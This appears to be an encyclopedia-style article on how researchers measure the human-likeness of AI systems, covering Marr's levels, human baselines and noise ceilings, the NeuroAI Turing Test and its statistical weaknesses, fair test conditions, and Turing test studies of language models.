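# Measuring how human-like AI systems are

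## What does it mean to call a machine human-like?

In artificial intelligence (AI), human-likeness is the degree to which a machine resembles people in the answers it gives, the mistakes it makes, how uncertain it is and how much its answers vary. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's, and psychologists have used computer programs as models of human thought for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made the question of human-likeness more pressing because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and converse fluently. Observers have described them both as digital people and as alien minds.

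Neither description is based on an agreed measure. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that human-like intelligence has no universal definition. *CogGym* (2026), a project that tests AI models on experiments from cognitive science, states that the field still has no standard way to measure how well machines simulate human thought.

### Human-like and human-level

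A human-level system matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task, regardless of method. Ying and colleagues distinguish this from being human-like, which also requires similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers. The two can differ widely, as they do in subtraction.

An ordinary computer is well above human level at subtraction, but its method is not human-like at all. For example, it reliably gets 63 − 29 right, but it holds both numbers in binary, as strings of ones and zeros. It flips every digit of 29, adds one, adds the result to 63 and discards the extra digit on the left, which leaves 34. Schools don't teach children to subtract this way.

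Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, built a program with the opposite profile, which did written subtraction by following separate if-then rules. When they left out a rule, or added one from another kind of arithmetic, the program made mistakes that schoolchildren make. One well-known mistake is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 63 − 29 comes out as 46. Young and O'Shea compared the program with ten-year-olds' work on more than 1,500 problems. Simple changes to its rules accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. Similarly, Brown and Van Lehn, in *Repair Theory*, had a catalogue of systematic subtraction errors from thousands of students' work and wanted a theory that would predict which ones learners make.

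An accuracy score would rank the faulty program below the computer, even though the faulty program is the better guide to children's arithmetic. High performance also doesn't guarantee human-likeness. Momennejad (2022) points out in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* that chess programs that beat every human player do not produce human-like sequences of moves.

### Marr's three levels

"How it does something" can mean several things. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that to understand an information-processing system, we should study it at three levels. A supermarket cash register illustrates them.

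The computational level describes what problem the cash register solves and why it solves that one. It adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry whenever a column passes nine. The implementation level describes which physical parts carry out the steps, such as gears in an old register and transistors in a new one.

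A child adding up a bill on paper and a machine adding in decimal can solve the same problem by the same steps, though the child uses a brain and a pencil and the machine uses transistors. A machine that adds in binary solves the same problem by different steps. Whether a machine "adds like a person" therefore depends on whether we are comparing the problem, the steps or the physical parts.

Ying and colleagues apply these levels to AI and conclude that a machine could be human-like at any one level but not the others. Their definition covers only behaviour, which they place closest to the computational level because it concerns which outputs follow from which inputs, not how the system produces them. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuinely thinking.

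Even the top level is hard to specify for language models, because developers optimise them to predict text, whatever task a user later sets. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and cites an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in writing. Someone counting letters one by one has no such reason to do better at 30. A test that used only 30-letter lists would make the model appear to be solving the counting problem and would miss the influence of text prediction.

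A more recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on transcripts of psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts people's choices very well and that its internal activity resembles recordings of human brain activity. But the internal activity of other models, including some without this extra training, also closely resembles brain recordings. The paper concludes that neither kind of match establishes that Centaur works by the mechanisms of human thought.

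### The four axes of comparison

Researchers can't observe a person's algorithm directly, so they have to infer it, and easy questions reveal little about it. On 58 − 23, a child who subtracts correctly, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and a computer all answer 35. On 63 − 29, the second child answers 46, while the other two answer 34. Different methods often agree on ordinary problems but fail on different ones, so comparing machines with people requires more than one kind of test. The main tests fall along four axes.

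| Axis | Question | Example from subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Given the same inputs, does the machine respond as people do, errors and variation included? | Does it answer 46 to 63 − 29 about as often as ten-year-olds do? |
| Generalisation | Does it extend what it has learned to new cases as people would? | After practice with two-digit numbers, does it treat three-digit ones as a child would? |
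| Robustness | When inputs become distorted or unusual, does it fail where people fail and cope where people cope? | Does a smudged digit mislead it only when it would mislead a child? |
| Internal workings | Do the states and steps between input and response resemble those in a human mind or brain? | Does it go column by column, and borrow? |

Most evaluations of AI test level and address none of these. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that almost all of them report accuracy on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and do not check consistency, robustness, generalisation or mechanism. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, a review of two case studies, likewise recommends varying the tasks and finding out how a system solves them.

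A good result on one axis is weak evidence about the others. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* treats as an open question whether systems with similar internal representations also behave similarly. Momennejad describes a case where they did not. Image-recognition networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, became popular as models of how monkeys and humans recognise objects, and researchers used their inner layers to predict the responses of real neurons. But the same networks misclassified pictures after changes too small for a person to notice.

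The word "alignment" in that title means resemblance, as it often does in this literature. In AI safety, it usually means making AI pursue the goals people intend, which a system could do without being human-like, and vice versa.

### Base models and post-trained models

With language models, the answer also depends on which version someone tests. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a news story.

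Developers make a base model usable through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or to reason step by step towards correct answers. For chatbots, they train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that, to predict human writing well, a base model has to simulate the people and characters in it, with their goals, moods and styles. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. On this view, "is it human-like?" could be a question about the Assistant or about the network that produces the Assistant, and the answers may differ. Anthropic's summary of the theory, also titled *The persona selection model*, calls the Assistant human-like and leaves open whether the system itself is.

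Anthropic also writes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" for AI assistants, and that its staff would not know how to train one without it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the reverse, but mostly because it uses "human-like" in a different sense. Anthropic is referring to assistants that express joy at solving a problem or describe themselves as human. Binz and colleagues measured how well models predict the responses of individual participants in psychology experiments, and found that post-trained models did worse than the base models they came from.

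### Resemblance, impression and imitation

People use "human-like" to describe a property of the system, which tests along the four axes try to measure. They also use it for a user's impression of the system and for a designer's decision to imitate people. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, call the user's impression anthropomorphism and the designer's imitation anthropomimesis. The distinction matters to them because it affects who should answer for any harm. If a user attributes feelings to a machine that wasn't designed to seem human, responsibility may lie more with the user, though Axelsson and Shevlin make an exception for children and other vulnerable people. If a company has aggressively designed the machine to imitate people, responsibility lies with the company.

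Impression and imitation often go together, but each can occur alone. People see a happy or sad face in a car's headlights whether or not anyone designed one, an example from *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025). Conversely, a robot with too many human features can strike people as fake. Imitation also varies in depth. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, picked out keywords and echoed them back as a therapist might. Shevlin classes it as "weak" anthropomimesis, limited to the surface, and counts ChatGPT and Gemini as "robust" because they come much closer to human patterns of thought and behaviour. Díaz and colleagues reserve the word "humanlikeness" for design choices, while Ying and colleagues use it for measurable resemblance, so readers have to check which sense an author intends.

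How human-like a chatbot seems can easily change with its design. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, almost 68% of 1,100 people rated the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like after about four minutes. In the second, some of the 2,400 participants chatted with a version that had a human name, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warmer manner. Its human-likeness rating was about 0.4 points higher, on a five-point scale, than that of a deliberately machine-like version of the same model.

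When asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. Ratings like these are good evidence about users, but they provide little evidence about whether a system errs, learns or represents the world as people do.

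### Why measure it

The oldest motive is to understand the mind. A program that reproduces children's subtraction errors is a hypothesis about how children subtract, and a language model could be a similar hypothesis about much more of human thought. Matching behaviour isn't enough for this purpose, because the scientist also wants to know whether the machine goes through the same steps as a person.

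Simulation is less demanding. Researchers want to try experiments on artificial participants before recruiting real ones, and companies want to test products on simulated customers. Binz and colleagues also list simulated patients for training psychiatrists, simulated pupils for planning lessons, and forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy. None of these uses requires a machine that thinks like a person, as long as its answers, mistakes and variety match those of the people it stands in for.

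Human-likeness also matters to users, because they have to guess what an AI system will get right. Ying and colleagues argue that people find it easier to predict and work with a system that reasons in familiar ways. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, a news report on a 2024 study, gives some evidence that systems that reason differently are harder to predict. Researchers showed participants whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then asked whether the same respondent would get a related question right. They gathered nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's performance quite well and language models' performance much worse, because the models' strengths do not cluster as a person's do.

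The same problem matters more when safety is at issue. Marks and colleagues contrast three pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien with inscrutable goals, and something like a digital human. Each picture suggests different ways to predict and control the system's behaviour, so a developer who holds the wrong one may look for the wrong dangers. Whether AI needs to be human-like to be safe is a separate, disputed question.

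Human-likeness is the wrong goal for some tasks. Ying and colleagues name theorem proving, writing programs and predicting protein structure, where correctness does not depend on what people think and copying human errors may do harm. They argue the opposite for judgements of humour, social appropriateness or moral permissibility. These questions often have no answer key, and people disagree about them, so Ying and colleagues would compare a machine with the whole spread of human answers.

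## Which people is a machine compared with, and how close is close enough?

Most AI benchmarks attach one official answer to each question, even when the question is about humour or morality. Ying and colleagues checked how often people give those answers. They drew 30 items from each of nine well-known benchmarks and recruited 117 people online, who completed 2,685 trials. Participants judged, for example, whether a remark was ironic, whether an action was morally permissible, or what a character in a story believed. They gave each judgement on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking an option, then used a second slider to show how confident they were.

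People agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine tasks. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions (88%) and lowest on a task about whether remarks were supportive (45%). People probably still did better than guessing on that task. It has three labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so chance would be 33% by the rule the study uses elsewhere, one divided by the number of options, though Ying and colleagues put it at 50%. In one case of disagreement, the benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, while participants rated it 69.4 on average, with 100 meaning definitely supportive.

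The 30% disagreement is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, because each item received only about 4 to 22 ratings, some participants may have been careless, and the conversion from slider ratings to labels was crude. On the supportiveness task, for example, a rating of 33 counted as unsupportive and 34 as neutral. Still, a model with a perfect score on these benchmarks would agree with the labels far more often than people do, so it would not be human-like.

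### Disagreement and uncertainty

Replacing the official answer with a majority vote solves only part of the problem, because it still hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people find a joke funny and 40% don't, a model that always answers "funny" matches the majority label and gets a perfect score without reproducing any of the disagreement. Ying and colleagues prefer to compare the model with the whole distribution of human answers, which avoids this.

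The same distribution of answers can come about in different ways, however. In 2015, people argued over a photograph of a dress that looked blue and black to some and white and gold to others. If the split was even, the population as a whole would look maximally uncertain, although almost everyone was sure of what they saw. A sound so faint that each listener had to guess whether it was there could produce the same even split. If we ask a model about the dress many times and half its answers are "blue", it matches the population but doesn't resemble any person in it, because people don't see the dress change colour from one question to the next.

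Ying and colleagues found disagreements of the first kind in their own data. Ratings of the item "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" clustered at both ends of the irony scale. This is why they collected confidence separately from judgement. They suggest having a model answer as a particular person or subgroup, and checking that its answers are consistent with one another before combining the simulated people into a population. They also warn that some disagreement comes from badly worded questions, which people read in different ways, and reveals little about how people think.

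### Whose answers count

A machine can resemble one reference group and not another. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, asked 120 people to judge seven sentences that earlier researchers had classified as grammatical or ungrammatical. One was "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." It is grammatical and means that the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. But participants gave it 1.44 on a seven-point scale, close to fully ungrammatical. Their average judgement contradicted the earlier researchers' classification on six of the seven sentences.

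Goldberg and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a new sentence with the same structure. The model rated it 3 under the instructions the participants had received, and 7 when told to answer as professional linguists would. Changing the prompt moved its rating from near the lay judgement to the expert one. A claim that the model judges grammar "like a human" therefore means little unless it specifies which humans and which prompt.

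The reference group can also be a single person. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models used someone's personal data to simulate that person's replies. Five strangers picked the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. The samples are tiny, but the result makes sense because only the acquaintances knew what that particular person would say.

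Many reports leave out even basic facts about the people they compare machines with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemistry and biology, has developers state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the machine's.

### Comparing two spreads of answers

Once researchers have the distributions of human and model answers, they need a number for the gap between them. Ying and colleagues mention two common measures, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. As an invented example, suppose 80% of people call a remark supportive, 10% neutral and 10% unsupportive, and three models answer as follows.

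| | Unsupportive | Neutral | Supportive | KL divergence from people | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 100% | infinite | 0.3 |

The KL divergence measures how badly the model's frequencies predict the human answers. For each option, we divide the share of people who chose it by the model's share, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the share of people. Then we add up the results. For model A, that gives 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.39. Model B gets the same score, because the order of the options doesn't affect the result.

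The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. To turn the human answers into model A's, we move 40% of them one step, from supportive to neutral, which gives a distance of 0.4. For model B we move 40% of them two steps, which gives 0.8.

Model C always answers "supportive", so its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to answers that a fifth of people chose. (Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every option.) Yet it is the closest of the three by Wasserstein distance, because most people say "supportive" and only a fifth of the answers have to move. A researcher who cares most about variety could reasonably choose a different model from this table than one who cares most about how far answers are from people's, so researchers should choose the measure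 before they see the results.

### How similar people are to one another

Neither measure has a pass mark. Requiring a score of zero would be too strict, because two groups of ten people asked the same question would rarely give exactly the same spread of answers. Researchers use two reference points to interpret a score, which are easy to confuse.

The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach, given the noise in the human data. To estimate it for a brain recording, researchers show a person the same pictures many times, split the recordings into two halves and correlate them. Suppose the correlation is 0.64. Each half is the person's true response plus noise, so the correlation between the halves is roughly the product of their correlations with the true response, or 0.8 × 0.8. A model that reproduced the true response exactly would therefore correlate at only about 0.8 with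 either half, and a model that scores 0.6 has reached about 75% of the ceiling.

The human-human baseline uses a second person, instead of the model, to predict the first person's responses. People really differ, so one person usually predicts another less well than the noise ceiling allows. If the second person scores 0.6, the same as our model, then the model is as similar to the first person as the second person is, even though its score is well below the ceiling.

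Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want researchers to report both the noise ceiling and a baseline from comparing brains with each other, which often ends up in a paper's supplement. The meaning of a model's score depends on both numbers. If no model reaches the baseline, the models can still improve. If models reach a baseline close to the noise ceiling, researchers can learn nothing more from the benchmark and should find a harder one. If models reach or exceed a low baseline and the data are good, then people vary a lot and the models probably reflect their average.

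### A formal definition

Feather and colleagues turn this idea into the most explicit criterion so far, the NeuroAI Turing Test, named after the field that uses AI systems as models of the brain. A machine passes if its behaviour and its internal activity both differ from a person's by no more than one person's differ from another's.

To apply it, we give the same inputs to a group of people and to a model. Write Xᵢ for the responses of person i and Xₘ for those of the model. The responses may be answers, reaction times or brain recordings. Then choose a measure M of how far apart two sets of responses are, and collect two sets of distances:

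- person-to-person: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different people i and j
- model-to-person: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every person i

With four people, there are six person-to-person distances and four model-to-person distances. A statistical test compares the two sets under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis at a significance level chosen in advance, such as 5%, and if a summary such as the mean or median does not suggest that the model-to-person distances are systematically larger "or otherwise different".

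The definition leaves the measure M open, so each choice of M gives a different version of the test. Feather and colleagues regard this as a strength, because researchers can choose a measure to suit their question and can't tune a model to just one. But the claim that a model "passed the NeuroAI Turing Test" is incomplete unless it names the measure. Almost any model will pass under a very forgiving M, which is why *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes allowing only the strictest mappings that still match one animal's brain to another's.

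### Failing to find a difference

The pass rule itself has a more serious problem. A model passes when a test fails to detect a difference, and a test with very little data will often miss one. A study with three people, for example, gives three person-to-person distances and three model-to-person distances. The rank-sum test, one of the tests Feather and colleagues suggest, puts all six in order and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, so even in the most extreme case, where all three model distances are larger than all three human ones, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. The test therefore can't reject any model at the usual 0.05 level, not even one that produces random numbers. The comparison of means or medians might catch such a model, but the definition sets no threshold for that comparison.

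Adding people helps, but less than the number of distances suggests. Ten people form 45 pairs, but each person appears in nine of them, so the distances violate the assumption of independence behind standard tests such as the rank-sum test. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, when they applied the framework to brain scans of ten people. They used 50 pairs but calculated their uncertainty as if they had ten observations.

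Feather and colleagues accept that the test is lenient when data are scarce, which they see as a problem with the data. They argue that science can only rule models out, never prove that one is the real thing, so researchers should keep testing the surviving models on larger and more varied datasets. That is a fair way to choose between theories, but it means that a pass shows only that a model has not yet been ruled out, which is much weaker than showing that it is indistinguishable from a person. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) raises the same issue about Turing's original test. A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the two respond identically, or because the judge is not very good.

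An equivalence test is the standard statistical way to show that two things are close enough, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends it for checking whether a shrunken model still performs like the original. The test starts by assuming that the two differ by at least a set margin, rather than not at all, and the data must provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. It is usually run as two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out a difference below minus the margin. At the 5% level, both tests pass when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and the margin.

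*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives an example of equivalence testing, although it compares two AI systems rather than a system with people. Listeners' ratings of the two differed by 0.115 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, inside a margin of 0.25 either way, so the systems counted as equivalent. With a quarter as many ratings and the same average gap, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.34, which extends past the margin. An ordinary test would then show even less evidence of a difference, but the systems would no longer count as equivalent, because in an equivalence test too little data counts against the claim.

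A difference can also be detectable but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, and the margin for counting results as close enough was ten. With enough data, almost any two things will differ detectably, so it is more useful to ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.

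Researchers must decide how large a difference still counts as close enough. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose three points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically differ from each other by more than that. The same reasoning suits human-likeness, since the human-human baseline already shows how much variation we accept among people. A tight margin, however, requires many participants. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a margin of 0.05 standard deviations when comparing an experiment's effect on people with its effect on a model. By its formula, the study would need more than 2,100 people in each condition, even if the two effects came out identical and the model's responses were unlimited.

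### The problem of the average

Even with sound statistics and a large sample of people, a model that differs from them no more than they differ from one another might still resemble none of them.

A model that always gives the average human answer looks closer to people than they are to each other, only because it leaves out the variation between individuals. Suppose a question has a numerical answer, the average human answer is μ, and person i answers μ + eᵢ, where the deviations eᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance s². Two people differ by eᵢ − eⱼ, and because the variances of independent deviations add, their expected squared difference is 2s². The model differs from person i by eᵢ alone, so the expected squared difference is s². Adding up the squared differences over many questions keeps the ratio at two to one.

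A model that always gives the average answer can be closer to people than they are to each other, which is clearest when people are split. If half of them answer 0 and half answer 100, the average is 50 and the variance, s², is 2,500. Two people picked at random either agree or differ by 100, so their average squared difference is 5,000. A model that answers 50 is always off by 50, so its average squared difference from a person is 2,500, even though nobody answered 50.

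By this measure, a model can be as close to people as they are to each other even if its average answer differs from theirs. Suppose people's answers have variance s², and the model's answers have variance v and a mean that differs from the human mean by b. The expected squared difference between the model and a person is then s² + v + b². For two people it is 2s², so the two figures are equal when v + b² = s². A model with the same mean and variance as people meets this condition, but so does one that always gives the same answer, one human standard deviation away from the human mean.

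Feather and colleagues recognise the effect and compare it to the wisdom of crowds. They note that language models' annotations often agree with human ones better than another person's do. Their definition is ambiguous about whether a model that is too close to people passes. On a literal reading it should fail, because its distances are "otherwise different". But their summary requires only that the model differ from brains no more than brains differ from each other, which the average satisfies easily.

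One solution is to compare each person with the average of the others. Höfling and colleagues did this with the average of the other nine people, as well as comparing each person with another individual. In the simple model above, a person's expected squared difference from the average of nine others is s² + s²/9, or about 1.1s², which is a much harder standard for an average-like machine to meet. This baseline is useful if the aim is to predict the typical response, because a machine should not be marked down for being average in that case.

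If the aim is to stand in for individuals, we also need to measure how much the machine varies. The mean squared difference between two independent answers from the model is 2v. If this figure and the model-to-person figure must both equal the human 2s², then v has to equal s² and b has to be zero. A model that always gives the average human answer therefore no longer passes. Feather and colleagues suggest a similar, stricter version of their test for models that include some source of variation, such as different random starting points, in which copies of the model should vary as much as individuals do. This check covers only the mean and the amount of spread, so a model whose answers cluster around one value could still pass when people's answers cluster around two. Comparing whole distributions would reveal that difference.

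### The same test for both

People's scores depend heavily on how they are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before or after it. Accuracy ranged from 66.9% when people glimpsed the picture before learning the question to 81% when they knew the question and took their time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who only had a glimpse and 6 beat the people who could search the picture. Readers of most benchmark reports can't tell which comparison they are looking at. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit for its participants.

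Goldberg and colleagues found a similar reversal with text. An earlier study had reported that people understood short puzzles about who kissed or avoided whom better than language models did. When people could look back at the statement while answering, they got 85.2% right, compared with GPT-4's 81%. When the statement disappeared before they answered, they got 73%, which put GPT-4 ahead. Goldberg and colleagues consider the second condition more natural. But a language model still has the statement in its input when it answers, so letting people reread looks like the closer match. A newer model from OpenAI's o1 series got all the puzzles right, but the choice of condition still affects whether the older models' errors were evidence of a deficit that people don't share.

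Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because infants and animals can't take the tests that adults take. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it shows. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and that they drop their toys only because they lack control of their hands.

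Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with a case in which an apparent difference shrank:

- *Limit machines like people.* People usually can't see the tiny changes that fool image networks. But when researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to make them mistake a cat for a dog also made the cat look more dog-like to people.
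- *Limit people like machines.* Networks confidently called some patterns of visual noise a "crossword puzzle". People found this absurd, but when they had to choose from the network's own list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance.
- *Fit the task to each.* People's ability to recognise a cropped picture collapsed below a certain size, while networks' accuracy faded gradually. But researchers had selected the crops using people. With crops selected using networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

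Some differences between people and machines remain after researchers check the test for unfairness. Image networks of the time performed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that would explain their poor performance.

How far to equalise conditions for people and machines depends on the claim. If someone wants to know whether a machine has the same underlying ability as a person, mistakes caused by tired eyes or a short memory can obscure the person's ability. If they want a machine that predicts what people will do, it should predict those mistakes too, so the human data should come from people in their ordinary circumstances.

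### Instructions, practice and task demands

People in a psychology experiment usually get an explanation and some practice before the trials begin, while a model often gets one prompt. Ying and colleagues credit Andrew Lampinen's 2024 work on nested sentences with showing how much it matters to match these conditions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tried this on a memory task called n-back, in which participants see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the one n steps earlier. The models received practice sequences with feedback and moved on after two correct answers in a row. With this practice, Google's Gemma 2 27B did better when n was two and worse when n was three. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B kept its 99% score when n was two but dropped significantly when n was three. Human-style practice evidently doesn't always help a model, so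 giving models and people the same procedure may not make the task equally difficult for both.

Researchers can also exclude models that haven't understood the task. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with published human data on 13 kinds of psychological task, then repeated the comparison using only the models that reached a minimum level on each. Several differences between the models and people remained, so confusion about the instructions is less likely to explain them.

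The format of a question can also hide a model's knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models in two ways. For grammar, they asked each model which of two sentences was better, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also checked, without asking, which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The direct check generally gave better results, because the model didn't also have to interpret a question about grammar. For reasoning problems, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between given ones.

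The extra demands hurt smaller models most, much as they do younger children. This interaction with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier. A small model that fails where people succeed may therefore be more like them than its answers suggest.

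The more lenient format is not always fairer, because giving the machine every allowance and people none would bias the comparison in the machine's favor. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite bias, which it calls "anthropofabulation" and which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Ying and colleagues' study helps correct that idea, since the people in it agreed with the official answers about 70% of the time.

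### Test items in the training data

Language models may also have seen the test before. Many studies of whether models understand other minds use the Sally-Anne test, developed for young children. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child says where Sally will look. A child who answers "where she left it" understands that Sally has a false belief. The story and its answer are all over the internet, and Ying and colleagues point out that a model may simply have learned them from its training text. They also consider the test too narrow to stand for the whole ability, a question of construct validity.

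An answer key that leaks into a model's training data pushes the model towards the right answer, which can make it look less like people, who make mistakes. A leaked article about the experiment can instead push it towards the typical human mistake, so that it seems human-like on that test without sharing whatever causes the mistake in people.

Researchers can reduce the risk by writing new items with the same structure, as Goldberg and colleagues did when they changed the patient, the nurse and the clinic into a student, a teacher and a school. New items need new human data, since the published answers are for the old ones. Some comparisons are less vulnerable to leaks. Hu and Frank used several datasets that were public before the models' training ended, but they were measuring the gap between two ways of asking the same thing, and had no strong reason to expect a leak to help one more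 than the other.

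## Can people tell a machine's behaviour from a person's?

The NeuroAI Turing Test is named after a much older test in which a human judge, rather than a statistic, decides whether a machine resembles a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that answering the question by looking at how people use those words would amount to an opinion poll.

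In the imitation game, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Turing's original criterion has a human baseline. If men posing as women fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine that also manages 30% has done as well as they did, even though the interrogator usually catches it. Modern versions leave out gender. A judge talks to a person and a machine, both try to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart. People often quote another pass mark, a correct identification rate of at most 70% after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's separate prediction about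 machines around the year 2000.

### Language models in the three-party game

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, began with a test in which the judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA 22%, and real people only 67%. This test should be easier for a machine than one with two partners side by side, where the judge can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is a machine.

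Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the three-party version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with results first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and as the human the judge had to identify. Each judge had a split screen and up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

The language models played under two kinds of instructions. A basic prompt told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. A persona prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine over the person this often:

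| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Undergraduates judged Llama to be the human in 45% of games, which counts as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. As with the NeuroAI Turing Test, such a pass is weak evidence, since 45% in 108 games is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges weren't just guessing. The judges did catch it, but ELIZA is so crude that this doesn't show they could have detected a subtle difference.

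Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. Reversing every verdict would have identified the real human in those games, so the judges did detect a difference between the model and people, but they misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does. They also suggest that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

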